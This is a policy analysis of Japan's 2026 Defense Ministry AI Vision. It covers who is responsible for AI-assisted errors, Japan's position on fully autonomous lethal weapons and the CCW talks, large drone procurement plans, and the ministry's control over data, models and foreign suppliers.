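Yamazoe asked who would take responsibility if the use of AI led to a wrong command or action. A senior ministry official answered that the ministry would continue to consider this. The ministry had already declared four days earlier that humans bear responsibility, but that principle rules out only the AI. It does not help an investigator choose between the officer, the commander, the person who set the threshold and the minister.

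Under the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which Japan joined in 2004, a state is already responsible for everything its armed forces do in a conflict. If an SDF unit bombs a school, Japan is responsible, regardless of what software the unit used or who made it. A supplier might owe the ministry money under a contract, but that would not reduce Japan's responsibility.

Holding individuals responsible is much harder. A war crime generally requires intent and knowledge, so an officer who attacks a school honestly believing it is a barracks has usually not committed one, even if the officer was careless. Commanders can be guilty of failing to prevent crimes they should have known their subordinates were about to commit, but a computer program is not a subordinate and can't commit a crime. This gap in the law existed before AI, but AI could widen it by producing more honest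 mistakes.

Japanese law offers other routes. The penal code punishes professional negligence that causes death, and since the constitution forbids special tribunals, an ordinary court would have to try the officer. The court would presumably ask what a careful officer would have done in the same position. The officer with 40 proposals an hour has only 90 seconds for each, too little for a five-minute check, so the court might find that a careful officer would have done much the same. Under the State Redress Act, the state compensates people whom its officials have wrongfully harmed, and it can recover the money from an official only in cases of intent or gross negligence. It is far from clear whether foreign victims of a wartime attack could use the act.

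CISTEC, a Japanese organisation specialising in security export controls, warns that the question of responsibility becomes especially serious if people leave both the decision and the action entirely to AI. The first principle is meant to prevent that. But a person who is formally responsible and has no real chance to prevent a mistake is a convenient scapegoat. Kahn and colleagues see automation bias mainly as human error, except where an organisation's procedures require operators to follow recommendations without thinking. A procedure that leaves no time for thought has nearly the same effect, so investigators should look at whoever approved it.

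A footnote in the 2024 policy, again drawing on the civilian guidelines, defines accountability as bearing factual and legal responsibility for AI and creating the conditions that make this possible. For the officer, those conditions would include enough time, the right to refuse a proposal without harming their career, and a record of what was on the screen. The officer's superiors would also have to sign off on the threshold and the number of proposals per hour.

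The execution plan names a person responsible for a project, but that person may manage only its deadlines and budget, and could have moved to another post years before the SDF use the system in a war.

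## The statement on fully autonomous lethal weapons

The first principle assumes that a human can still intervene in the system. The Vision has a single sentence on lethal weapons that don't allow this, which 小島 quotes in full. In it, the ministry writes that Japan has declared it has no intention of developing fully autonomous lethal weapons beyond human involvement. 日本時事新聞 reports that the sentence comes under the second principle, on law and rules. The ministry is only repeating what Japan has already declared, so the details of the commitment have to come from the earlier declarations.

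### From "no plan" to "no intention"

Japan made most of these declarations at talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. The treaty restricts weapons that cause needless suffering or strike civilians and soldiers alike, and its members add a separate protocol for each type of weapon. They began informal talks on autonomous weapons in 2014, and a group of government experts has continued them since 2017. Japanese legislators have discussed the subject since 2015, according to Akimoto's *International Regulation of "Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems" (LAWS)*.

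In April 2016 the Japanese delegation said the government had no plan to develop robots "with humans out of the loop", which might kill indiscriminately. Japan's *Possible outcome of 2019 Group of Governmental Experts and future actions* (2019) likewise states that there was "no plan" for fully autonomous lethal weapons. But its next paragraph adds that Japan intended to develop and operate autonomous weapons under "meaningful human control", because they save labour.

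Japan (2024) gave the fullest account of its position in a paper for the United Nations in May 2024, two months before the first AI policy. In it, Japan changed "no plan" to "does not intend", which is slightly stronger because a government can have no plan for a weapon it would like to have one day. It also replaced "meaningful human control" with "an appropriate level of human judgment", which is close to the US Department of Defense's wording and allows the human role to vary more with circumstances.

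In the same paper, Japan went further than the ministry does in the Vision. It wrote that the development and use of such weapons "must not be permitted internationally". It gave three reasons:

- Without human involvement a weapon may not do what its users intended, and may harm civilians.
- It can be difficult to identify the commander or operator responsible for an attack.
- The law of war binds the parties to a conflict, and a machine is not a party.

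Japan also argued that weapons with some autonomous functions can reduce human error if people keep an appropriate level of judgement. It has therefore never opposed autonomy in weapons as such.

### What the sentence leaves open

A later Cabinet could drop this intention without asking the Diet, because no Japanese statute contains it. A court would probably not treat the sentence as a legal promise either. In 1974 the International Court of Justice decided that France was bound by its public announcements that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. But France had announced what it would do, while Japan has stated only an intention and has resisted binding rules in the same talks.

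The sentence also covers only development. Prime Minister Satō Eisaku made Japan's non-nuclear principles much broader in 1967, ruling out possessing nuclear weapons, making them and letting others bring them into the country. The Vision has no such wording about buying or using autonomous weapons. The 2024 paper partly fills this gap by also rejecting use. Buying a fully autonomous drone from a foreign manufacturer would therefore not contradict the sentence, and the 2025 review process would not catch it, but the drone would contradict Japan's stated position and its use would break the Vision's first principle.

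The word "fully" leaves the most room for interpretation. The December 2025 draft of the Geneva expert group's *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025) describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. Japan used nearly the same description in 2024, but only to define which weapons the talks should cover. It wants to ban a much smaller group, those that operate "completely without human involvement". For the rest, it wants restrictions on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of an attack.

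So a weapon that picks its own targets within limits set by an officer can count as a lethal autonomous weapon in the Geneva talks without being "fully autonomous" as Japan uses the term.

Taken literally, "completely without human involvement" describes almost nothing, because a person always activates the weapon. Japan wrote in 2019 that lethal autonomous weapons did not yet exist. The 2024 paper makes the phrase more specific by adding that the weapons to be banned lack an appropriate level of human judgement and cannot operate within a responsible chain of command. But it joins these conditions with "and", so a weapon might have to meet all of them before Japan would call for a ban. The 2025 guideline is stricter because its reviewers ask about human judgement separately.

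The Vision doesn't define "lethal", and the meaning isn't obvious. In 2019 Japan suggested limiting the rules to weapons designed to kill people directly. That could exclude a torpedo, which is designed to sink a ship, although the crew may drown. The 2024 paper refers to "lethal force", which seems to include the torpedo.

### A gun, a drone and a swarm

A Phalanx gun in automatic mode fires without an order, but Japan does not regard such a weapon as fully autonomous. In 2019, Japan argued that highly automated weapons already in service should remain unrestricted because their design ensures meaningful human control.

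That is reasonable for a gun that reaches only a few kilometres and normally fires at uncrewed targets. But the crew's control over the switch does not prevent every mistake. In June 1996, during an exercise west of Hawaii, the Japanese destroyer *Yūgiri* used its Phalanx and shot down an American A-6 aircraft that was towing the practice target. Investigators found that the officer in charge had given the order to fire too early. Both of the aircraft's crew ejected and survived.

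In a harder case, an officer sends a drone to a 20-by-20-kilometre area of sea, programmed to attack any landing ship it finds there within four hours. The officer can call the drone back but does not approve the individual attack, and nobody knows at launch which ship it will hit. This fits the Geneva description. Japan's sentence almost certainly doesn't cover it, because the officer has limited the type of target, the place and the time, as Japan recommends.

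How much human judgement those limits contain depends on which ships are in the square. If they all belong to an invasion fleet, choosing the area is practically the same as choosing the target. In a busy shipping lane, the software makes the crucial decision about whether a ship is a ferry or a landing ship. A ferry travelling at 20 knots crosses the square in just over half an hour, so an officer who made sure before launch that no ferries were there knows very little about which ships are there three hours later.

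Now suppose the officer sends fifty of these drones, which divide the targets among themselves, and the enemy jams the radio link. The Japanese phrase in the Vision, 人間の関与が及ばない, literally means that human involvement does not reach the weapon, which describes this swarm well. But the ministry could answer that humans were involved when they set the limits and launched it. The sentence does not specify whether involvement has to last until the attack.

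As with the uncrewed boat, the designers have to choose beforehand whether the drones return or carry on when they lose contact. Japan's 2024 paper lists self-destruction and self-deactivation among the possible safeguards. There is a strong military objection to making the swarm return, because an enemy who knows it will do so can defeat it with just a jammer. The ministry's March proposal that cut-off units carry on with their own AI doesn't mention weapons that choose targets, but the same reasoning could easily apply to them.

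One compromise would be to let a drone finish an attack on a ship that an officer has already approved, and make it return in every other case. A person would still have approved every attack, but the swarm would lose much of its advantage against new targets. The Vision's sentence does not require this compromise.

### What happened in Geneva

The expert group finished its first task shortly before the review conference, adopting its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. The report contains "elements" for a future document, many of which match Japan's position. Under these elements, states should keep autonomous weapons under responsible human command, limit their targets, duration and area, and make it possible to stop them where feasible. The group also agreed that responsibility cannot pass to a machine. Its description of these weapons excludes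 cases in which the person planning or carrying out the attack decides on the specific target and the timing.

The treaty's seventh review conference met from 16 to 20 November, ending a week before the ministry published the Vision. The states did not agree to open negotiations on a binding protocol, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), which cites the adopted final document on the UN disarmament office's website. They gave the expert group two more years to write a document and left the document's legal status open.

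| Proposal or decision | What the group would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | Draft for the 2027 meeting of parties | 25 in 2027 |
| Proposal in a conference document | A new protocol | Draft for the 2028 meeting of parties | 15 a year |
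| Decision of the conference | A document whose legal nature remains open | Report to the 2028 meeting of parties | 10 a year |

The decision moves the talks forward a little, because the group could previously only collect elements for a text and can now draft the text itself. In 2028 it is to recommend whether states should adopt that text as a binding protocol. But the group works by consensus, so one opponent can block such a recommendation. The conference could not even adopt its own agenda or rules of procedure.

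Most governments appear to want more. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count halfway through the conference. On 29 October, 163 states had voted in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee to call for negotiations. The United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus voted against, and nine states, including China, abstained. States will miss the 2026 date by which the UN secretary-general had asked for a binding instrument, a request that Japan's delegation in Geneva noted in a summary of the talks.

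### Would a treaty help?

Supporters of a treaty argue that waiting is dangerous because the weapons are already coming into use. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) points to their use in Ukraine. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned before the conference that failing to act would leave civilians exposed to rapidly advancing technology. The seven states in the table wanted to settle the remaining disagreements during negotiations rather than hold another round of discussions first.

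The International Committee of the Red Cross called the result a missed opportunity, 日本時事新聞 reports. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose behaviour nobody can predict, and to restrict the rest. It also complained that the expert group had mostly restated general principles of humanitarian law without agreeing on what to ban. States have banned a weapon before anyone used it in war, when they adopted a 1995 protocol against lasers designed to blind people.

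The United States prefers a non-binding document because states can revise it as technology changes and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also argues that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians if people use them properly, and that nobody has shown a need for new legal limits. The point about revision has some force, since a definition written in 2026 may fit the weapons of 2035 badly, but the same flexibility makes it easy for states to abandon the document in a war.

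Japan has been closer to the American side. The Japan Times (2021) reported that Japan, the United States and others blocked moves towards binding rules at the previous review conference. In its 2024 paper Japan asked for "effective rules" and said expressly that it was not asking for "legal bindingness". In its *Working paper* (2025) it again asked for effective rules and a balance between security and humanitarian concerns. On 7 September 2026 its disarmament ambassador, Ichikawa Tomiko, called for universal rules that "can command consensus" and for the talks to stay within a convention that includes the major powers (*Statement delivered by Ambassador ICHIKAWA Tomiko*, 2026). She did not say whether the rules should be binding. 日本時事新聞 could not confirm from published documents what Japan said at the November conference.

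The newspaper defends this caution. Russia and North Korea opposed negotiations in October and China abstained, so a treaty without them would bind Japan but not those neighbours. This objection is serious because Japan expects to defend itself against much larger forces.

This argument is less convincing for the weapons Japan says it will not develop anyway. Japan would give up almost nothing under a treaty limited to those, even if no neighbour joined. It has accepted one-sided limits before. It belongs to the treaty banning anti-personnel mines and chaired the members' meeting in 2025, although China, Russia, North Korea and the United States have not joined. A plausible explanation for its reluctance is that negotiators might agree on broader limits that would restrict the drone in the square of sea. Japan has good military reasons to want that drone, but its declaration about "fully"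 autonomous weapons doesn't help anyone judge whether Japan should have it.

In the Vision, the ministry promises to contribute "actively and constructively" to international principles and norms. It takes no position there on a treaty.

### The plan to buy 52,000 unmanned assets

While the talks continue, Japan is preparing to buy unmanned assets on a much larger scale. The ministry's budget request for fiscal 2027 lists them as its second priority, after AI. Its fiscal 2026 budget plan already included 100.1 billion yen for them, and the ministry wants to complete SHIELD, a layered coastal defence of unmanned assets, during fiscal 2027. In the March paper, it said it wanted to make more use of unmanned assets than any other organisation in the world.

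The revised Defense Buildup Program could go much further. According to the Chinese portal Sina, Kyodo reported on 23 September that a draft provided for more than 50,000 unmanned assets. CCTV News put the number at about 52,000 from fiscal 2027 to 2031.

| Type | Number | Tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Long-range attack drones | About 10,000 | Hitting targets on land |
| Surveillance drones | About 7,500 | Collecting information and keeping watch |
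| Anti-ship drones | About 1,300 | Attacking ships |
| Ground vehicles | About 1,200 | Supporting combat units and guarding bases |
| Underwater vehicles | About 200 | Laying mines and using long-range missiles |
| Surface boats | More than 30 | Rescue and launching missiles |

These add up to about 20,000, and more than half of them are attack drones. The list leaves out roughly 32,000 of the planned assets. The missing assets could well include small drones for front-line units, but that is a guess.

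CCTV reported an estimated cost of about 7 trillion yen for AI and unmanned assets together, six times the figure in the current programme. That would be about an eighth of the defence budget of just under 60 trillion yen Kyodo reported in November. Officials expected funding to be a central issue, and the government could still cut the numbers before it adopts the programme.

The reports give the drones' tasks but not how autonomous they will be. A long-range drone that flies to the coordinates of a fuel depot does not need to choose a target, because an officer has already picked the depot. In that respect it resembles a slow cruise missile. An anti-ship drone has to find a target that has moved since launch. Either an operator selects the ship over a video link, which an enemy can jam, or the drone's software selects it.

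A manufacturer could also deliver a drone with software that waits for an operator's approval and later send an update that removes this step. The Diet therefore learns little about how autonomous the SDF are becoming by counting drones. It would learn more by asking, for each type, who selects the target, how long that selection remains valid and what the drone does when it loses contact. The ministry could answer at least the first question in public without helping an enemy much, though it would have good reason to keep the exact response to jamming secret.

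## Control of data and choice of suppliers

Anyone who can change a weapon's software can also change how much say a human has in using it. The ministry will buy much of its AI from companies, some of them foreign, so it had to decide who controls the software after the sale.

Under the fourth principle, the ministry must be able to use the technology and data it needs, continuously and "autonomously". It decides for itself when to update, improve, stop or replace an AI system, even if a company built the system and still maintains it. The third shift, in which the ministry chooses its AI and keeps improving it, has the same aim. 小島 thinks this is probably the most notable point in the document. The Japanese word for "autonomous" (自律) also appears in "fully autonomous lethal weapon", but here it refers to the ministry rather than the software.

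Some of these powers are harder to secure than others. Anyone with access to the switch can stop a model that labels ships. To update it, the ministry needs either a willing supplier or its own engineers and the right to alter the model. Replacing it is harder still, because the new model has to work with the same cameras, maps and databases, and the analysts have to learn how it tends to behave.

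### Finding the data first

日本時事新聞 reports that the ministry calls data a "strategic asset" and wants its staff to share a sense of crisis, because the SDF cannot fight without data. The most urgent task is an inventory, which should record each dataset's name and contents, who is responsible for it, where it is stored, how secret it is, how often it is updated and on what terms others may use it.

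With the inventory, a team that wants to train a model on winter photographs of ships could find out in minutes, for example, that a patrol squadron has 200,000 of them, and whom to ask. Without it, the team might telephone one base after another or buy worse pictures from a company. The update dates would also reveal neglected databases, like the one blamed for the strike on the school in Minab. But an inventory doesn't oblige the squadron to share its photographs. It would also be useful to a spy, since it lists what the SDF know and where they keep it, so the ministry will have to guard it as carefully as the data.

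The next step is to put data in common formats. If one service records radar contacts in Japanese time and another in Coordinated Universal Time, their timestamps will differ by nine hours. A ship travelling at 15 knots covers 135 nautical miles in that time. Software that combines the records without converting the times could show one ship as two, or put it on the wrong side of an island. The ministry plans to use international standards and those of allied governments, which should help it exchange data with US forces and move data between different companies' products.

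### Getting out of a contract

The SDF gradually become dependent on a supplier as they add photographs, corrections and settings to its system each month, because this makes leaving more expensive. The ministry therefore intends to check whether it can take out its data and specifications when a contract ends and move them to another system.

The specifications matter as much as the data. A file with ten million radar contacts is of little use if it has a column headed "K7" containing numbers from 0 to 4 that only the former supplier can interpret. The ministry could avoid this by asking for a trial export before it signs the contract and checking whether a competing supplier's engineers can read the file.

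Checking whether the SDF could leave a supplier is weaker than requiring that they can. A project office could find that its data can't be moved to another supplier and still buy the product because it is the best available. The reported wording also covers data and specifications but not the trained model. If a company spends two years adapting its model to Japanese photographs, much of the result is in the model's numerical settings, or weights. The SDF could take every photograph to a new supplier and still have to begin the training again. A contract can settle who owns the adapted weights, but a company is unlikely to hand over weights from which a competitor could copy its main product.

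The ministry also wants to compare costs over a system's whole life, including operation, updates, repeated testing and human checks. This can change which system is cheaper. For example, a system that costs 1 billion yen to buy and 600 million a year to run comes to 7 billion over ten years, while one that costs 3 billion to buy and 300 million a year to run comes to 6 billion. The estimate should also include the cost of leaving a supplier.

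All of this requires people who can judge a product. According to 小島, the ministry wants to keep the core skills in Japan, from defining what a mission needs to evaluating, improving and running the AI. If two companies each advertise 95 per cent accuracy, a ministry without skilled testers could only compare those claims. With testers, it could try both models on photographs that neither company has seen, and might find that one scores 91 per cent and the other 78.

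### Why not make everything in Japan?

The ministry wants to compare products on performance, safety and continuity of supply, and not choose one merely because it is Japanese or foreign. It writes that the autonomy it seeks does not mean making everything domestically.

A Japanese supplier can also create problems for the ministry. Komatsu, a construction machinery maker, stopped developing new armoured vehicles for the SDF in 2019. A Japanese company can raise its prices when no competitor is left, or refuse to disclose how it trained its model. A Japanese model will probably run on American chips. Good contracts and capable testers protect the ministry from some of these problems, whatever the supplier's nationality.

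But a supplier's nationality matters for one risk, which is that a foreign government can order its companies to stop an export and the Japanese ministry can't overrule it. The Defense Science and Technology Board had a similar concern when it advised in April that Japan should develop and manage its own command-support software, because such software is central to decisions on national defence. The board's argument is much stronger for a system that helps a commander choose targets than for a translation tool, where the ministry can reasonably buy the best product and change it later.

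小島 finds the aim of avoiding dependence ambitious, since American companies dominate the market. He guesses that the ministry takes the use of American models for granted and wants to decide for itself when to switch or stop them. This seems the most plausible reading, though it describes a fairly modest kind of independence, closer to a careful customer's than a producer's.

### Three projects in the budget request

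The ministry's budget request for fiscal 2027, published three months before the Vision, suggests how the ministry might apply the principle. The decision-support system for the Joint Operations Command is the most sensitive AI project in the request. The ministry wants to use existing foreign technology to get the system into service early, while strengthening Japanese technology. *Akahata* describes the system as the first use of AI in the SDF's command and control system.

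The "AI Orchestrator" would sit between the users and several AI models. Fortune (2026) describes it as a platform for combining different AI systems while keeping their selection and operation under the ministry's control. Such a program might send a satellite image to one model and an intercepted radio message to another, then combine the answers. If a better image model appears, engineers can connect it without rebuilding the rest.

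This is the part of the request that comes closest to a technical version of the fourth principle, but it has limits. Two models can respond differently to the same instruction, so each replacement needs new tests. The orchestrator also becomes the one component that is hard to replace. If a single company builds it and also supplies the main model, the ministry may end up more dependent on a supplier than before.

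The third project is the most secret part of the ministry's cloud, tentatively named the "highly classified sovereign cloud". A cloud is a group of shared computers that users reach through a network, and "sovereign" usually means that the country controls where the data are, who can read them and whose law applies. The ministry wants to use it to collect and share data for its AI systems quickly and safely. It had already begun designing a common cloud for the three services, according to its fiscal 2025 budget document (Japan's Ministry of Defense, 2025).

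A sovereign cloud requires more than locating the computers in Japan. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American courts can order companies under US jurisdiction to hand over data they control, even if the data are stored abroad. The ministry can reduce this risk by encrypting the data and keeping the keys, but an AI model usually has to work with decrypted data. For the most secret material, the ministry would therefore also need to control the computers that run the model.

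In its overview of the request, the ministry doesn't price any of the three projects separately or name a supplier. The request totals 8,890.8 billion yen, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Defense Ministry Eyes Record 8.9-T.-Yen Budget for FY 2027* (2026), but many items have no amount yet. 清谷 (2026), in *防衛省による国民の目を欺く前例なき160超の事項要求*, counts more than 160 such items. He expects the total to exceed 10 trillion yen and argues that requests without amounts weaken civilian control because the Diet and the public can't follow the spending.

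There is a precedent for a large increase. *Akahata* reports that the request for fiscal 2023 had more than 100 such items, and that the final budget was about 1.2 trillion yen higher than the request. The Diet still sees the amounts before it votes on the budget early in the new year, but by then the Cabinet has made its choices, and legislators have only a few weeks to ask whether the ministry considered a second supplier.

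The choice of supplier seems to have been open for most of the year. On 29 June, the Chinese business news outlet Yicai reported that the ministry was considering an American company's AI system. On 10 August, according to the Chinese outlet Kankan News (看看新闻), the Japanese newspaper *Yomiuri* reported that the government was studying a command system with Japanese AI at its core and advanced foreign AI added. At the end of August, Fortune reported that officials were still considering foreign AI, Japanese AI or a mixture. Palantir is only a guess, though an obvious one because the ministry has studied Maven so closely. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries' existing work for the Joint Staff doesn't show that it will build the new system.

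Starting with foreign software and adding a Japanese core later could make sense. The SDF would get a working system soon and learn what they need by using it. But the temporary choice could become permanent. After five years, thousands of officers will know the foreign product and the data will be arranged to suit it, so a Japanese replacement would have to be much better to justify switching. Before signing the first contract, the ministry should set a date for comparing the two systems if it means to replace the foreign one.

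### Working with US forces and deciding alone

The ministry wants closer interoperability with the United States in situational awareness, decision support and data use. It also wants Japan to keep making its own decisions, and The Straits Times reports that this includes managing critical data. How much the two aims conflict depends on what the allies share.

If Japan and the United States share only data formats, a track from an American destroyer can appear on a Japanese map, and each side analyses it with its own software. Japan gives up little independence this way. If they use the same command software, they can work faster, but Japan may disrupt the connection if it changes products. If they also use the same model, they can no longer check its output against a different one. When the model mistakes a ferry for a landing ship, an American colleague may confidently repeat the mistake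 to a Japanese officer who calls to check.

The case for close integration is still strong. In a war over Japan's south-western islands, Japanese and American forces might both fire a limited supply of missiles at the same fleet. Without a shared picture, they could send six missiles at one ship and none at the next. Integration would also let the SDF draw on American experience with command software and keep pace with American decisions, as the ministry wants.

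Japan has to make some judgements that the United States cannot make for it. If an enemy attacked American ships, for example, the Cabinet would have to decide whether the attack threatened Japan's survival. If its evidence were an American model's summary of American satellite images, the Cabinet would formally make the decision but could not really check the facts. Japan's independence in such decisions depends at least as much on its own satellites, radars and analysts as on who wrote the software.

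*Akahata* fears that the SDF will become part of a US system whose errors have already led to strikes on civilian facilities. Buying American software would not alone make the SDF part of that system, since it does not put Japanese units under American command. Still, the SDF could reduce the risk by sharing data formats with US forces but analysing the data separately. This would preserve most of the military benefit and give Japanese officers their own analysis to compare with the American one.

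### Daimon's objection

The choice of supplier is also relevant to an objection raised by Daimon Mikishi, the Communist legislator. According to CCTV News, he warned that a purchased AI system would not itself be subject to Japan's exclusively defence-oriented policy. A company that builds command software for US forces designs it for American law and methods, and the United States claims a wider right to use force before an attack than Japan does.

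The software might calculate that a strike on a missile launcher has an 80 per cent chance of success now and a 30 per cent chance in an hour, and so recommend striking now. The calculation may be correct, but the software may have no field for whether Japanese policy allows the use of force yet.

The Vision's principles on human judgement and on compliance with Japanese law are a partial answer. In law, they are enough to rebut the idea that the policy stops applying once the ministry buys a program, but they do less to relieve the pressure on a commander who has seen the 80 per cent fall to 70.

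The fourth principle could help here, if the ministry uses it. Engineers able to alter the software could keep counterstrike options locked until the government has made the legal decision to use force and an authorized person has entered it. They could also test what the product recommends when an enemy is fueling its missiles but has not begun an attack. If a supplier won't allow such changes, the ministry has a good reason to reject the product for this purpose, however well it performs elsewhere. The government would still have to judge when an attack has begun, but the lock would prevent the software from offering counterstrike options before that judgment is made.

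### If the model disappears

Governments and companies have already cut off military users' access to technology. In March 2025 the US government suspended Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images it had been providing, then restored access later that month. In September 2025 Microsoft stopped supplying some cloud storage and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after press reports that the unit had used the company's cloud for mass surveillance of Palestinians. Ukraine depended on American help and Israel is a close partner of the United States, so good relations with a supplier's country do not guarantee continued access.

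What Japan could still do would depend mainly on where the model runs and what the contract allows.

| How the SDF use the model | What happens after a withdrawal | What they still have |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On the supplier's computers, through a network | It can stop within minutes | Data stored elsewhere and any other model already connected |
| On the ministry's computers, with a licence that needs renewal | It works until the licence runs out | Some time to prepare a replacement |
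| On the ministry's computers, with a permanent right to use it | It keeps working without the supplier's updates | A model that becomes outdated unless Japanese engineers can retrain it |
| A Japanese model on the ministry's computers | It keeps working | The model and its developers, though new chips may have to come from abroad |

The orchestrator could switch to a second model, but that model may be worse. For example, the main model might search 10,000 satellite images a day and pass 200 to twenty analysts, who can study ten each. If the second model is less certain and passes on 600, 400 images will remain unopened every day until the ministry finds more analysts or improves the model. Somebody therefore has to decide beforehand which areas of sea come first.

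The inventory and the common formats would help most at this point. If the SDF have kept their photographs and the analysts' corrections in a readable form, engineers can start adapting the substitute the same day. They may first have to relabel thousands of photographs if the corrections were stored only in the withdrawn system.

In a large war, an American supplier would probably be more likely to give US forces priority for computing power and engineers than to withdraw completely from a close ally. The Japanese system would keep working, but more slowly, and a request for an urgent correction might wait a week. A contract can promise equal treatment, but the supplier would still have a limited number of engineers during a war, and the US government could order it to serve US forces first.

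Keeping a second model ready costs money every year, so it is another easy item to cut. The ministry could test fairly cheaply whether it needs to spend more on the second model by disconnecting the main one for a day during an exercise, without warning the analysts.
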